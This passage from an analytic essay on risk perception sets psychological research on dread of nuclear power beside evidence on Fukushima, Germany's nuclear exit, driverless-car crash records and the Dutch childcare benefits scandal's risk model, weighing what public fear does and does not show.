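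Everyone then rated each item on nine scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether it is new, how well scientists and the people exposed understand it, how soon the harm comes, whether it kills many people at once and how often an accident is fatal. The last scale measured whether people had learned to live with the risk or dreaded it at a gut level.

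Many of these ratings were correlated. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind such correlations, reduced the nine scales to two dimensions. One, which later papers call unknown risk, combines newness, delayed harm and lack of knowledge. The other, dread risk, combines catastrophe, fatality and dread, and in later studies also lack of control and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Nuclear power was an outlier on both. People saw X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar and much less dreadful.

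A follow-up, *Rating the Risks*, compared League members with students, members of a business club and professional risk assessors. The League members and students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items, and the business club ranked it eighth. The experts put it twentieth in the ranking that Slovic reprinted in *Perception of risk* (1987).

The experts' risk ratings followed estimates of annual deaths so closely that they seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Lay ratings were only moderately related to annual deaths. The League members and students expected nuclear power to kill fewer people in a normal year than any other item on the list, but they were thinking of abnormal years when they rated its risk. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous for nuclear power, and more than a quarter expected at least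 100,000.

The Reactor Safety Study, the US government's main assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year. The two sets of figures aren't quite comparable, because "prompt" excludes later cancers, which respondents may have included. Still, the disagreement was mainly about how bad a disaster could be and how much a very unlikely one should matter.

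In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. The order of the risks had hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.83), although participants now put handguns above nuclear power. Nuclear power had become much more familiar and ranked only tenth on the unknown factor, but it still had the highest rating on the dread scale, 5.28 out of 7.

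Dread is poor evidence of how many people a technology kills each year. In the 2013 ratings, major killers such as smoking (2.69), motor vehicles (2.56) and alcohol (2.06) scored below the average of 2.84 for dread, while commercial aviation, which kills very few Americans, scored 4.49. It is harder to test whether dread is evidence of a possible catastrophe, because catastrophes are rare.

These ratings also can't show that fear made anyone judge nuclear power risky. On the dread scale, participants rated how people in general react, so a participant could give nuclear power a 7 without being afraid of it. Researchers had to change people's feelings to find out whether feelings affect judgements of risk.

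### Whether feelings change judged risk

Risky activities that survive tend to be useful, because people usually ban or abandon dangerous things that do no good. Yet the more beneficial people think a technology is, the safer they often believe it to be. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, proposed that people rely on an affect heuristic, in which one feeling about a technology shapes both judgements.

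In their first experiment, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items. Half of the students had only about five seconds for each rating. Students who rated an item's risk higher tended to rate its benefit lower. The correlation, averaged across items, was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, as one would expect if people in a hurry rely on their feelings. The evidence was weak for nuclear plants, where the correlations were −0.30 with time pressure and −0.07 without, neither statistically significant.

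In the second experiment, 213 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each text covered only risks or only benefits. One described nuclear power's good safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale and raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned any benefit.

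Individual responses varied a good deal around the averages. The texts changed the rating they targeted only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, moved the opposite way in 23% and didn't change in the rest. Telling students that nuclear power had few benefits didn't make them think it riskier. Some students who changed both ratings may have reasoned from one to the other, since a plant with few accidents presumably has fewer shutdowns and supplies more electricity. Finucane and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule out such explanations.

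A later replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021), reports two larger studies that again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. They also replicated the exception, that information about low benefits left judged risk unchanged. More worryingly, the relationship could also depend on people's mood, which is not evidence about the risks or benefits of nuclear power.

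The pattern did not appear in the 2013 study or the original one from 1978, where average risk and average benefit across the 30 items were essentially unrelated. In those studies, different people judged the risks and the benefits, and each group was told to ignore what the other was judging. The affect heuristic may therefore be strongest when one person judges both.

Unpleasant feelings do not all affect judgement in the same way. In 2001 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people were pessimistic about risks and angry people were optimistic. A 2025 replication with 780 participants, *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, supported this for risk in general and for ambiguous events, but not for clearly negative ones. It is therefore unclear whether an angry opponent of a reactor would judge the chance of an accident differently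 from a frightened one.

### Electric shocks and tiny probabilities

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more specific charge in his 2002 article *Probability Neglect*. When people have strong feelings about an outcome, he argued, they attend to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He relied partly on a 2001 study by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked students how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

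| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When money was at stake, the amount the students would pay changed sensibly with the probability. When the shock was at stake, a probability 99 times as high raised the amount by only $3. If people respond to a meltdown as these students responded to the shock, reducing its probability from one in 10,000 to one in a million will hardly reassure them, and no one can tell from their fear which of the two figures is right.

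The result could also be explained by expected losses being easier to calculate for money than for shocks. A 1% chance of losing $20 is an expected loss of 20 cents, but a shock has no price to multiply by its probability. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people are less sensitive to probability for non-monetary outcomes in general, including ones that arouse little emotion.

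The same 2001 paper also reported that students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but preferred the kiss when each had only a 1% chance. Many Labs 2, a large replication project, tested this finding and got a tiny effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08), according to FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. This weakens the general theory that both results were meant to support, though it doesn't refute the shock result, which concerns something people want to avoid. Probability neglect plausibly explains some fear of nuclear power, but its best-known experiment provides too little evidence to show that it explains most of that fear.

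### Four readings of the same findings

Sunstein, Slovic, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and Roeser accept many of the same facts about how people judge risk but draw different conclusions from them.

| | What dread of nuclear power is | Is it evidence that disaster is likely? | Is it evidence that the risk is unacceptable? | What officials should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein | Mainly a reaction to a vivid worst case | Very little | Only if it survives accurate information | Inform people and rely on cost-benefit analysis |
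| Slovic | A response to qualities that death counts omit | Sometimes, where experts have overlooked something | Yes | Give both experts and the public a part in the assessment |
| Kahan | An expression of cultural commitments | Not by itself | It shows what the technology means to a group | Present information in ways that don't threaten a group's values |
| Roeser | Possibly a perception of unfairness or lack of consent | Only after a check against the facts | Yes, prima facie | Hold discussions in which people explain and criticise their emotions |

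Sunstein defends cost-benefit analysis because it shows officials the consequences that nobody fears. A public frightened of a reactor, for example, overlooks the smoke from the power station that would replace it. He counts fear itself as a harm and doesn't want governments to ignore people's values, but he thinks governments should respond to what people would want if they had the facts right. He also doubts that the qualities on Slovic's scales are as clear as they look. Whether a risk is voluntary, for instance, depends on how much it would cost to avoid, and moving away from a reactor is expensive.

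The instructions in the original study were about the chance of dying, which gives Sunstein some support. A participant who rated nuclear power as the riskiest item because it was unfair or involuntary was, strictly, answering a different question.

Slovic replies that experts' answers also depend on judgement, which is fallible. Slovic and colleagues describe how seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. A committee that reviewed the Reactor Safety Study was certain that the study had understated its uncertainty, so the odds of two million to one were much less reliable than they sounded.

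The same paper also describes the public's mistakes. People in one study thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, which in fact killed 11 times as many. Newspapers printed three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, and people's estimates resembled the coverage. Psychologists call this reliance on easily recalled examples the availability heuristic. An engineer who lists all the improbable ways buried waste could leak may therefore frighten an audience he meant to calm. The heuristic can also make experts too confident, because they don't think of failures missing from their diagrams. Slovic and his co-authors conclude that neither side clearly had the more accurate view of nuclear power's risks.

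Kahan thinks both men miss why people disagree. With Slovic and two other colleagues, he criticised Sunstein in the 2006 article *Fear of Democracy*. According to his theory of cultural cognition, people judge risks in ways that fit their idea of a good society. Those who favour equality and collective responsibility tend to think nuclear power dangerous, while those who favour authority and individual enterprise tend to think it safe. On this view, dread of nuclear power expresses a person's values, and so does the calm of someone who sees it as a human achievement.

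Kahan's best evidence is that information doesn't bring the two groups together. In a 2012 study of about 1,500 American adults, people in both groups who had more scientific knowledge and better numeracy saw less risk in nuclear power. But the difference was larger among those already inclined to favour the technology, so the groups' most knowledgeable members disagreed more than their least knowledgeable members. The public education the engineers wanted might have reduced fear but increased disagreement.

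Sunstein answered that cultural cognition is largely a source of error, since people with limited time and knowledge believe what their friends believe. He seems right that the theory can't justify anyone's fear. If egalitarians fear reactors because they are egalitarians, we have reason to doubt that their fear reflects how often reactors fail. The same doubt applies to their opponents' confidence in reactors, though Sunstein's emphasis on fear tends to obscure this.

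Roeser's reading follows from her view that moral emotions can be judgements of value. Through their fear of a reactor, people may notice that nobody consulted them, or that others get the electricity. The 2013 data allow a partial test of this. Across the 30 items, dread correlated strongly with fatality (0.75), lack of control (0.70) and catastrophe (0.68). Its correlation with involuntariness was only 0.39 and not statistically significant. These ratings fit Slovic's reading better than Roeser's, though none of the nine scales measured fairness. Someone who objects that nobody consulted her is also more likely to be indignant than afraid, and none of these studies measured indignation.

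### Fukushima

In the late 1970s, opponents of nuclear power told Slovic's group that they expected a serious reactor accident in their lifetime, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths and irreparable damage to a vast area. They were right that there would be a serious accident. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant after an earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut off outside power and a tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators. In 1980, Slovic and colleagues had given this type of accident, in which one cause disables supposedly independent safety systems, as one reason to distrust very small calculated probabilities.

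The opponents were wrong about the number of deaths. A United Nations forum estimated in 2005 that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most exposed people, though estimates for all of Europe run into the tens of thousands. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from Fukushima, that of a plant worker with lung cancer. The UN's scientific committee on radiation reported in 2021 that it knew of no harm to residents' health directly attributable to radiation and did not expect a detectable increase in cancer.

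Leaving was much more dangerous than the radiation. About 160,000 people left their homes, and more than 50 hospital patients and elderly care home residents died during or soon after the first evacuation. In 2013, Shuhei Nomura and colleagues reported that residents of several nursing homes died at 2.7 times the earlier rate after they moved. Local authorities in Fukushima prefecture have certified more than 2,300 deaths as related to the disaster, from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted treatment and suicide.

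It is unfair to compare the one death with the 2,300, as critics of public fear often do. The larger number covers the whole disaster, including people whom the earthquake or tsunami had made homeless. The smaller number includes only deaths that officials could attribute to radiation, and nobody can tell which individual cancers were caused by radiation and which would have occurred anyway. John Ten Hoeve and Mark Jacobson estimated in 2012 that the accident would eventually cause about 130 cancer deaths worldwide, with a range of 15 to 1,100. They assumed that even the smallest dose adds some risk, which other scientists dispute. Radiation deaths are also low partly because people left and because the wind blew most of the fallout out to sea.

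Even at the top of that range, though, the move probably killed more people than the radiation will. Philip Thomas and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the long-term relocation was not justified for any of Fukushima's evacuees, because the extra life expectancy it gave them was too small for what it cost. This strongly supports Sunstein, but it applies less well to the first few days, when officials didn't know how much radiation the reactors would release. The hospital patients died because the government ordered them out and they travelled for hours without proper care, not because of the public's dread. A better plan would have saved many of them even if everyone had been just as frightened.

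These counts don't show whether it was acceptable to impose the risk. The plant supplied electricity to the Tokyo region, while people in Fukushima lived with the danger, although the host towns got jobs and subsidies. In 2008 the plant's operator received an internal estimate that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but it did not build defences against one that high. A parliamentary inquiry called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the company, its regulators and the government. Residents who were indignant about this had good reason to be, however many cancers the accident caused. An accident can also destroy a community without killing many of its members, and an estimate of expected deaths leaves out that loss.

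### Germany's exit

In 2002 Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed itself within days of the Fukushima accident. It closed eight of the country's 17 reactors in 2011, and the last three shut in April 2023.

Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the cost of the closures by modelling how power stations would have run if the nuclear plants had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In the version published in 2022, they put the cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. In an earlier version, they had estimated about $12 billion a year and 1,100 extra deaths.

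A rough calculation shows how dangerous the reactors would have had to be to justify the closures. Suppose a major accident would cost €400 billion, about twice what the Japanese government estimated for Fukushima in 2016. If the closures cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, they would have to prevent one such accident every 50 to 130 years to break even. By 2011 the world's reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that forced very large evacuations. At that rate, the ten or so reactors that Germany closed by the end of 2017 would have had one roughly every 700 years. Two accidents are a small sample, but the true rate would have to be at least five times higher for the closures to break even.

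Defenders of the exit dispute the comparison, arguing that the promise to close reactors helped build political support for wind and solar power, so a Germany that kept its reactors might have built less of both. Coal generation has also fallen a long way since 2011, but it might have fallen faster with the reactors running. An estimate of the exit's costs therefore depends on what one believes would have happened without it. The calculation also leaves out nuclear waste and any objection to the risk that doesn't depend on its expected cost.

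Merkel gave a reason for her reversal beyond simple fear. She said she had accepted the remaining risk of nuclear power because she believed a technologically advanced country would avoid an accident like Fukushima, and the accident had proved her wrong. This was a reasonable lesson, but it supports checking flood defences and backup power more directly than a general exit from nuclear power, since German reactors don't face Pacific tsunamis.

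The ethics commission that she appointed acknowledged that Fukushima had changed how people saw the risks of nuclear power but not the risks themselves. Some members held that no one may weigh a possible nuclear catastrophe against ordinary benefits, a position close to the philosopher Hans Jonas's view of fear, while others were willing to do so. They all recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, arguing that Germany could replace it with something less dangerous.

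That ground can be challenged on the commission's own terms, because coal replaced much of the lost power in the short run. Pushker Kharecha and Makiko Sato estimated in 2019 that Germany and Japan could together have prevented about 28,000 early deaths between 2011 and 2017 by cutting coal instead of nuclear power. People downwind of a coal plant haven't consented to its smoke either, and some live in other countries and get none of its electricity. Anyone who opposed the reactors because they imposed a risk without consent had the same reason to demand that the coal plants close first.

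## Fear of driverless cars and their crash records

Driverless cars are the AI system for which it is easiest to compare what people fear with what happens, because cars crash every day and Waymo's driverless taxis now cover more than half a million miles a day. Reactor disasters, by contrast, are so rare that experts still disagree about how likely they are.

### Surveys of fear, before and after a ride

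The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, has regularly asked Americans whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car. In early 2017, 78% said yes, the same as a year before (Fortune, 2017). Another AAA survey later that year found 63%, but by 2019 the share was back above 70% (Automotive Fleet, *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019). Between those two surveys, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The share later rose from 55% to 68% within a year (CarList, *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*), and by January 2025 it was 61% (F&I and Showroom, *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech*, 2025).

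The cars can't have become that much more dangerous in one year. CarList links the jump in fear partly to fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that still needs a driver. If that is right, some of the fear of driverless cars came from crashes involving a different technology.

Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% of 5,119 American adults surveyed in February 2026 said they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car. Of those who had ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. But people who fear driverless cars are less likely to ride in them, so the gap partly reflects who chooses to ride. Cox Automotive, which sells software and services to the car trade, asked riders directly, and 83% said the ride had improved their opinion, according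 to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). This is better evidence of a change in opinion, though it relies on riders' memory of their earlier views. Cox's sample also may not be typical, since about one in five people in it had ridden in a driverless car, compared with 5% in Pew's.

Even if riding in a driverless car does reduce fear, the passenger learns almost nothing about crash risk from the ride. On Waymo's figures, one of its cars is in a crash with a reported injury about once every 1.5 million miles, and a human-driven car about once every 265,000 miles. A five-mile trip in either will pass without injury more than 99.99% of the time, so the likelihood ratio of an uneventful ride is almost exactly 1. A passenger can learn other things, such as how much room the car leaves for cyclists. But the relief probably comes more from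 the affect heuristic, since the ride would have been just as pleasant in a car several times as dangerous.

### Waymo's record and its critics

Waymo publishes the most detailed figures. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. It counts every crash that meets its criteria, whoever was at fault.

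| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 0.08 (0.03–0.16) |
| Injury when one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | 0.52 (0.42–0.64) |

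A rate ratio of 0.18 means Waymo's cars had 18% as many such crashes per mile as human drivers. The totals and intervals here are rough calculations from Waymo's published figures. They treat the human figures as exact and account only for chance, so they don't show whether the comparison is fair.

Waymo's reduction in crashes with a reported injury was largest for single-vehicle crashes (97%) and crashes between vehicles at intersections (96%). It was smallest for rear-end crashes, which the car in front can do little to prevent. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

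Waymo has an obvious interest in these results, though its methods have passed peer review and anyone can download the crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, did its own analysis and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). This is probably the best outside check, but it isn't wholly independent. No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage, so outsiders have to rely on Waymo's own figures, and Waymo's website lists an IIHS official among its research partners. IIHS also warns that the federal crash data aren't good enough to monitor the industry as it expands. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing only the mix of crash types, such as the share that happen at intersections. Its results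 are consistent with Waymo's, but they can't show how often any company's cars crash.

Critics also question the injury crash rate used for human drivers. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises that rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The true share may differ from city to city. Without any correction, however, the ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate for reported injuries would rise only from 0.18 to about 0.26.

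The choice of benchmark matters more. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while its estimate for human drivers ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The headline percentages therefore differ mostly because the human estimates do. Those estimates also include drunk and distracted drivers. Among people who had never taken a robotaxi, 64% told Cox they would want one to be "significantly safer" than a human driver. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan argued in 2021 that many people want this because they believe they drive better than average. Many of them are wrong, but a sober, attentive driver is right that the average doesn't reflect her own risk. Waymo says it can't calculate a local rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. To match Waymo, such drivers would have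 to cause injuries less than a fifth as often as the average, which seems unlikely.

A further objection is that driverless cars could make individual trips safer without reducing total injuries. Injuries should fall when a Waymo replaces a taxi, but when it replaces a bus ride or a walk, it adds a car to the road, and even very safe cars sometimes crash.

Waymo's crash record now gives someone in Phoenix a strong reason to give up the fear that a Waymo is more likely to injure her than a human driver is. People in Minneapolis have a weaker reason, because none of the cities in Waymo's data gets much snow. The record also provides little evidence about other companies' cars, while surveys like Pew's cover driverless cars in general.

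### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

The record says much less about deaths, because human drivers don't kill people very often per mile. Suppose that a driverless fleet is exactly as deadly as human drivers, who kill *r* people per mile. Over *m* miles the expected number of deaths is *rm*, and the chance of seeing none is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

This falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. A fleet must therefore drive about 3/*r* miles without a death before one can say, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers.

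At the 2023 rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, that comes to 238 million miles. But American roads have become safer since, which raises the requirement. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 in *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026), so a fleet would now need 273 million miles. The agency's estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, reported in FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026), would require 294 million. The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* estimates 1.12 for the same months, which would require 268 million.

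Waymo's 271.3 million miles fall in the middle of these figures. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same calculation in 2016 and got 275 million miles, which they said would take 100 cars more than 12 years of non-stop driving. Waymo drove about 51 million miles between April and June 2026 alone.

The calculation assumes no deaths, however, and people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit a line of cars waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. That September a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and a second car then hit and killed him. (A man also died in Dallas in August 2026 after a car knocked him into a Waymo, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), but Waymo's figures stop in June and don't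 cover Dallas.)

If deaths are counted regardless of fault, as Waymo counts crashes, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3 for a fleet with two deaths. At the 2025 rate, Waymo would need about 570 million miles, which it would reach around the end of 2027 at its present pace if nobody else died. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over the miles Waymo has driven so far, so two or more deaths are not evidence that Waymo is safer or more dangerous than they are.

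Neither of the two deaths looks like Waymo's fault, but anyone who excludes them for that reason also has to exclude the deaths for which human drivers weren't at fault. If that halved the human death rate, the number of miles required with no deaths would double to about 545 million, so excluding the two deaths would help Waymo's case very little.

These figures are rough. The national rate includes rural highways, where Waymo's taxis rarely go. It also counts a death in a two-car crash against the miles driven by both cars, whereas the count here attributes the whole death to Waymo. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to report deaths separately.

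The test is also hard for a good fleet to pass. A fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have a 22% chance of driving 273 million miles without a death. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that a fleet is dangerous, and the three serious crashes, compared with an expected 58, are a better guide. Since speeding and drunk driving cause many serious injuries as well as many deaths, a fleet that avoids the injuries will probably avoid most of the deaths. CleanTechnica's *Why autonomous vehicles need billions of miles* (2025) argues that proof will take billions of miles in a wider range of places. The range probably matters more than the total, because another billion miles in Phoenix would provide little evidence about driving on ice.

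### What crash rates leave out

In Austin, driverless Waymos illegally passed stopped school buses at least 19 times in the first months of the 2025–26 school year. HotNews.ro's *Waymo, divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident* reports, citing Reuters, that the company recalled more than 3,000 cars in December to correct the software and said the violations had caused no collisions. A parent who was afraid at the bus stop had noticed a danger that didn't appear in the injury statistics.

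An association of school transport officials estimates that human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses, roughly 40 million times a year. But each of those drivers makes a separate mistake, while a fault in Waymo's software is in every car that runs it. Waymo had already tried an update, but the school district reported five more violations afterwards.

If a bad update made every Waymo car cause injuries ten times as often as human drivers, and nobody noticed for a week, the fleet would have about 147 injury crashes at its present pace of about 3.9 million miles a week. That is nearly as many as the 183 in its whole record, but only about a sixth of the 841 that Waymo claims to have avoided, so the fleet would still be well ahead of human drivers overall. A fault that killed people might erase that lead. The fleet's past record is a poor guide to the risk of either kind of fault,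 because its miles were driven on many versions of the software. Fear of many driverless cars failing at once resembles the dread of nuclear power, and an average crash rate can't show that it is mistaken.

Residents also have little say in whether the cars drive past them. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from drop-off areas until it had fixed the fault, and Waymo refused. Texas now requires companies to get state authorisation, but it lets them certify for themselves that their cars can obey traffic law, as FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* explains. Human drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission either, but they must pass a test that someone else marks, so people can demand outside approval of driverless cars without being prejudiced against machines.

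Another concern is who is held responsible for a death. After Uber's test car killed Herzberg, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation. A Waymo has no backup driver to charge. A family can still sue the company, which is more likely than most drivers to be able to pay, but some people also want somebody to be punished. FOX 7 Austin reported a campaign group's poll in which 72% to 79% of people in three Texas cities supported mandatory fines when the technology malfunctions.

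How a car drives before a crash matters too. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. The car braked from about 17 mph to 6 mph, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo said that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. *Es hatte noch gebremst* (2026) points out that the company expressed no regret to the child or the family. Waymo's comparison is a good reply to the complaint that the car reacted too slowly, but not to the complaint that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child appeared, on seeing a blocked view and other children nearby. Federal investigators opened an inquiry into whether the car had been cautious enough, according to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*.

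It is harder to show that these concerns explain people's fear. The best evidence is about jobs and incomes. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in a late-2021 survey of 4,631 Americans, 85% expected driverless cars to cost jobs and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. Behram Wali, who led the study, concluded that these fears are directly tied to people's willingness to ride. But the richer and better-educated groups that were most willing to ride were also more likely to expect economic harm. Evidently, people can expect driverless cars to be unfair without being afraid to ride in them, so a figure like Pew's 71% is a poor measure of objections to unfairness.

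### Blame for the same crash

If Woods is right that people are biased against machines that make decisions, we would expect them to judge a driverless car more harshly than a human driver who does the same thing. In two studies published in 2021, Matija Franklin, Edmond Awad and David Lagnado tested this with descriptions of crashes, varying how difficult the driving situation was. Participants took the difficulty into account when assigning blame, but they blamed automated cars more than human drivers regardless.

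In three experiments with 2,677 participants, Julian De Freitas and colleagues (2025) described accidents that were another driver's fault. People held the maker of a blameless driverless car more liable than a blameless human driver. The driverless car attracted their attention, so they were more likely to imagine what it could have done to avoid the crash.

Awad and others got a different result in an earlier study, published in 2020, of cars in which a person and a machine share control. When only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the person more. A general prejudice against machines would have led them to blame the machine more.

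The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues come closest to showing a bias, because participants' judgements still leaned in one direction when the researchers stipulated that the car wasn't at fault. The extra blame in the 2021 studies is harder to call an error. A driver who misses a red light was briefly inattentive, whereas a company chose to put its software on the road and profits from it. Participants may have been blaming the company for that choice, and comparing the two crashes couldn't show that they were wrong to do so.

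### Why California suspended Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without drivers. It found that the vehicles weren't safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Officials said that Cruise had first shown them a video that ended before the dragging, and that they learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise insisted that it had shown them the full video. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that its staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor connection and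 hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

The department didn't base its decision on public fear or on how Cruise's crash rate compared with that of human drivers. One crash could hardly have established a rate, but it did show how the software behaved after a collision. A human driver who had just hit someone would probably have got out to look. Cruise's software responded to the collision by pulling over, and the company had to recall all 950 of its cars to change this.

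The finding about the video concerned whether the company had been honest, not how its cars drove. Indignation is a more natural response to dishonesty than fear is. The finding would apply just as well to a company with a far better crash record, because regulators calculate those records from what companies report.

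## Compassion and indignation in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

California's regulators were separate from Cruise and could stop it, but in the Netherlands the tax authority itself wrongly accused thousands of parents of cheating on their childcare benefit, and ministers and judges let it do so for years. In *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, Danielsen and Roeser (2025) argue that compassion could have alerted officials to the injustice, and that AI systems are incapable of compassion. Their argument depends partly on how much of the harm an AI system caused, since much of the harm came from rules that people wrote and applied.

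### One missing receipt

From 2005 the tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, using parents' estimates of their income and childcare costs, and corrected the amount later. Parents had to pay a share of the costs themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, officials reclaimed the benefit for the entire year.

Suppose a year of childcare cost €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000 and the mother should have paid €2,000. If she could show payments of only €1,500, she had accounted for 96% of the cost. Under a proportional rule she would have had to repay about €420, but under the all-or-nothing rule she owed the full €10,000.

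Officials made matters worse. When a team that the tax authority set up in 2013 to find organised fraud suspected a childminding agency, it stopped payments to all the agency's clients. Its best-known case, CAF 11, involved around 300 families who used an agency in Eindhoven. Officials also recorded many parents as showing "intent or gross negligence", which barred them from the usual repayment plans. In a 2020 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a state secretary acknowledged that officials had wrongly given some parents this label.

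Two parliamentary committees investigated the scandal. The first blamed parliament, ministers, the tax authority and the administrative courts in its report for the Tweede Kamer, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020). The government resigned a month later. The second committee examined fraud policy more widely and warned in its 2024 report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), that the same thing could happen again.

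### What the risk model did

In 2013 the tax authority also began to use a risk classification model, a self-learning program that scored applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Officials then checked the highest-scoring applications. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data. Amnesty International pointed out in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked a high-scoring application got no explanation of its score. Without one, they could hardly notice that the score was biased.

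Officials also used nationality when they looked for fraud without the model. After hearing that 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality might be committing fraud, they looked up thousands of other Ghanaian applicants. Separately, the tax authority kept a blacklist of about 270,000 possible fraudsters.

The model influenced whom officials checked, but it didn't determine how much parents had to repay or whether they got a repayment plan. The CAF 11 families came under suspicion because of their childminding agency, not because of the model. Without the model, fewer parents with foreign nationality would probably have been checked, but any parent who was checked could still have lost a year's benefit over a missing receipt. Under a proportional rule, the model would still have discriminated, but most families would have had debts they could pay.

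Danielsen and Roeser attribute more to the software. On their account, families ended up on a blacklist after tiny mistakes and "the system required them to pay back enormous amounts". But people applied the repayment rule, and the law behind it was eight years older than the model. This makes the scandal a weaker example of a machine replacing human judgement, though it may still be a good example of people judging without compassion.

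### From needs to compassion

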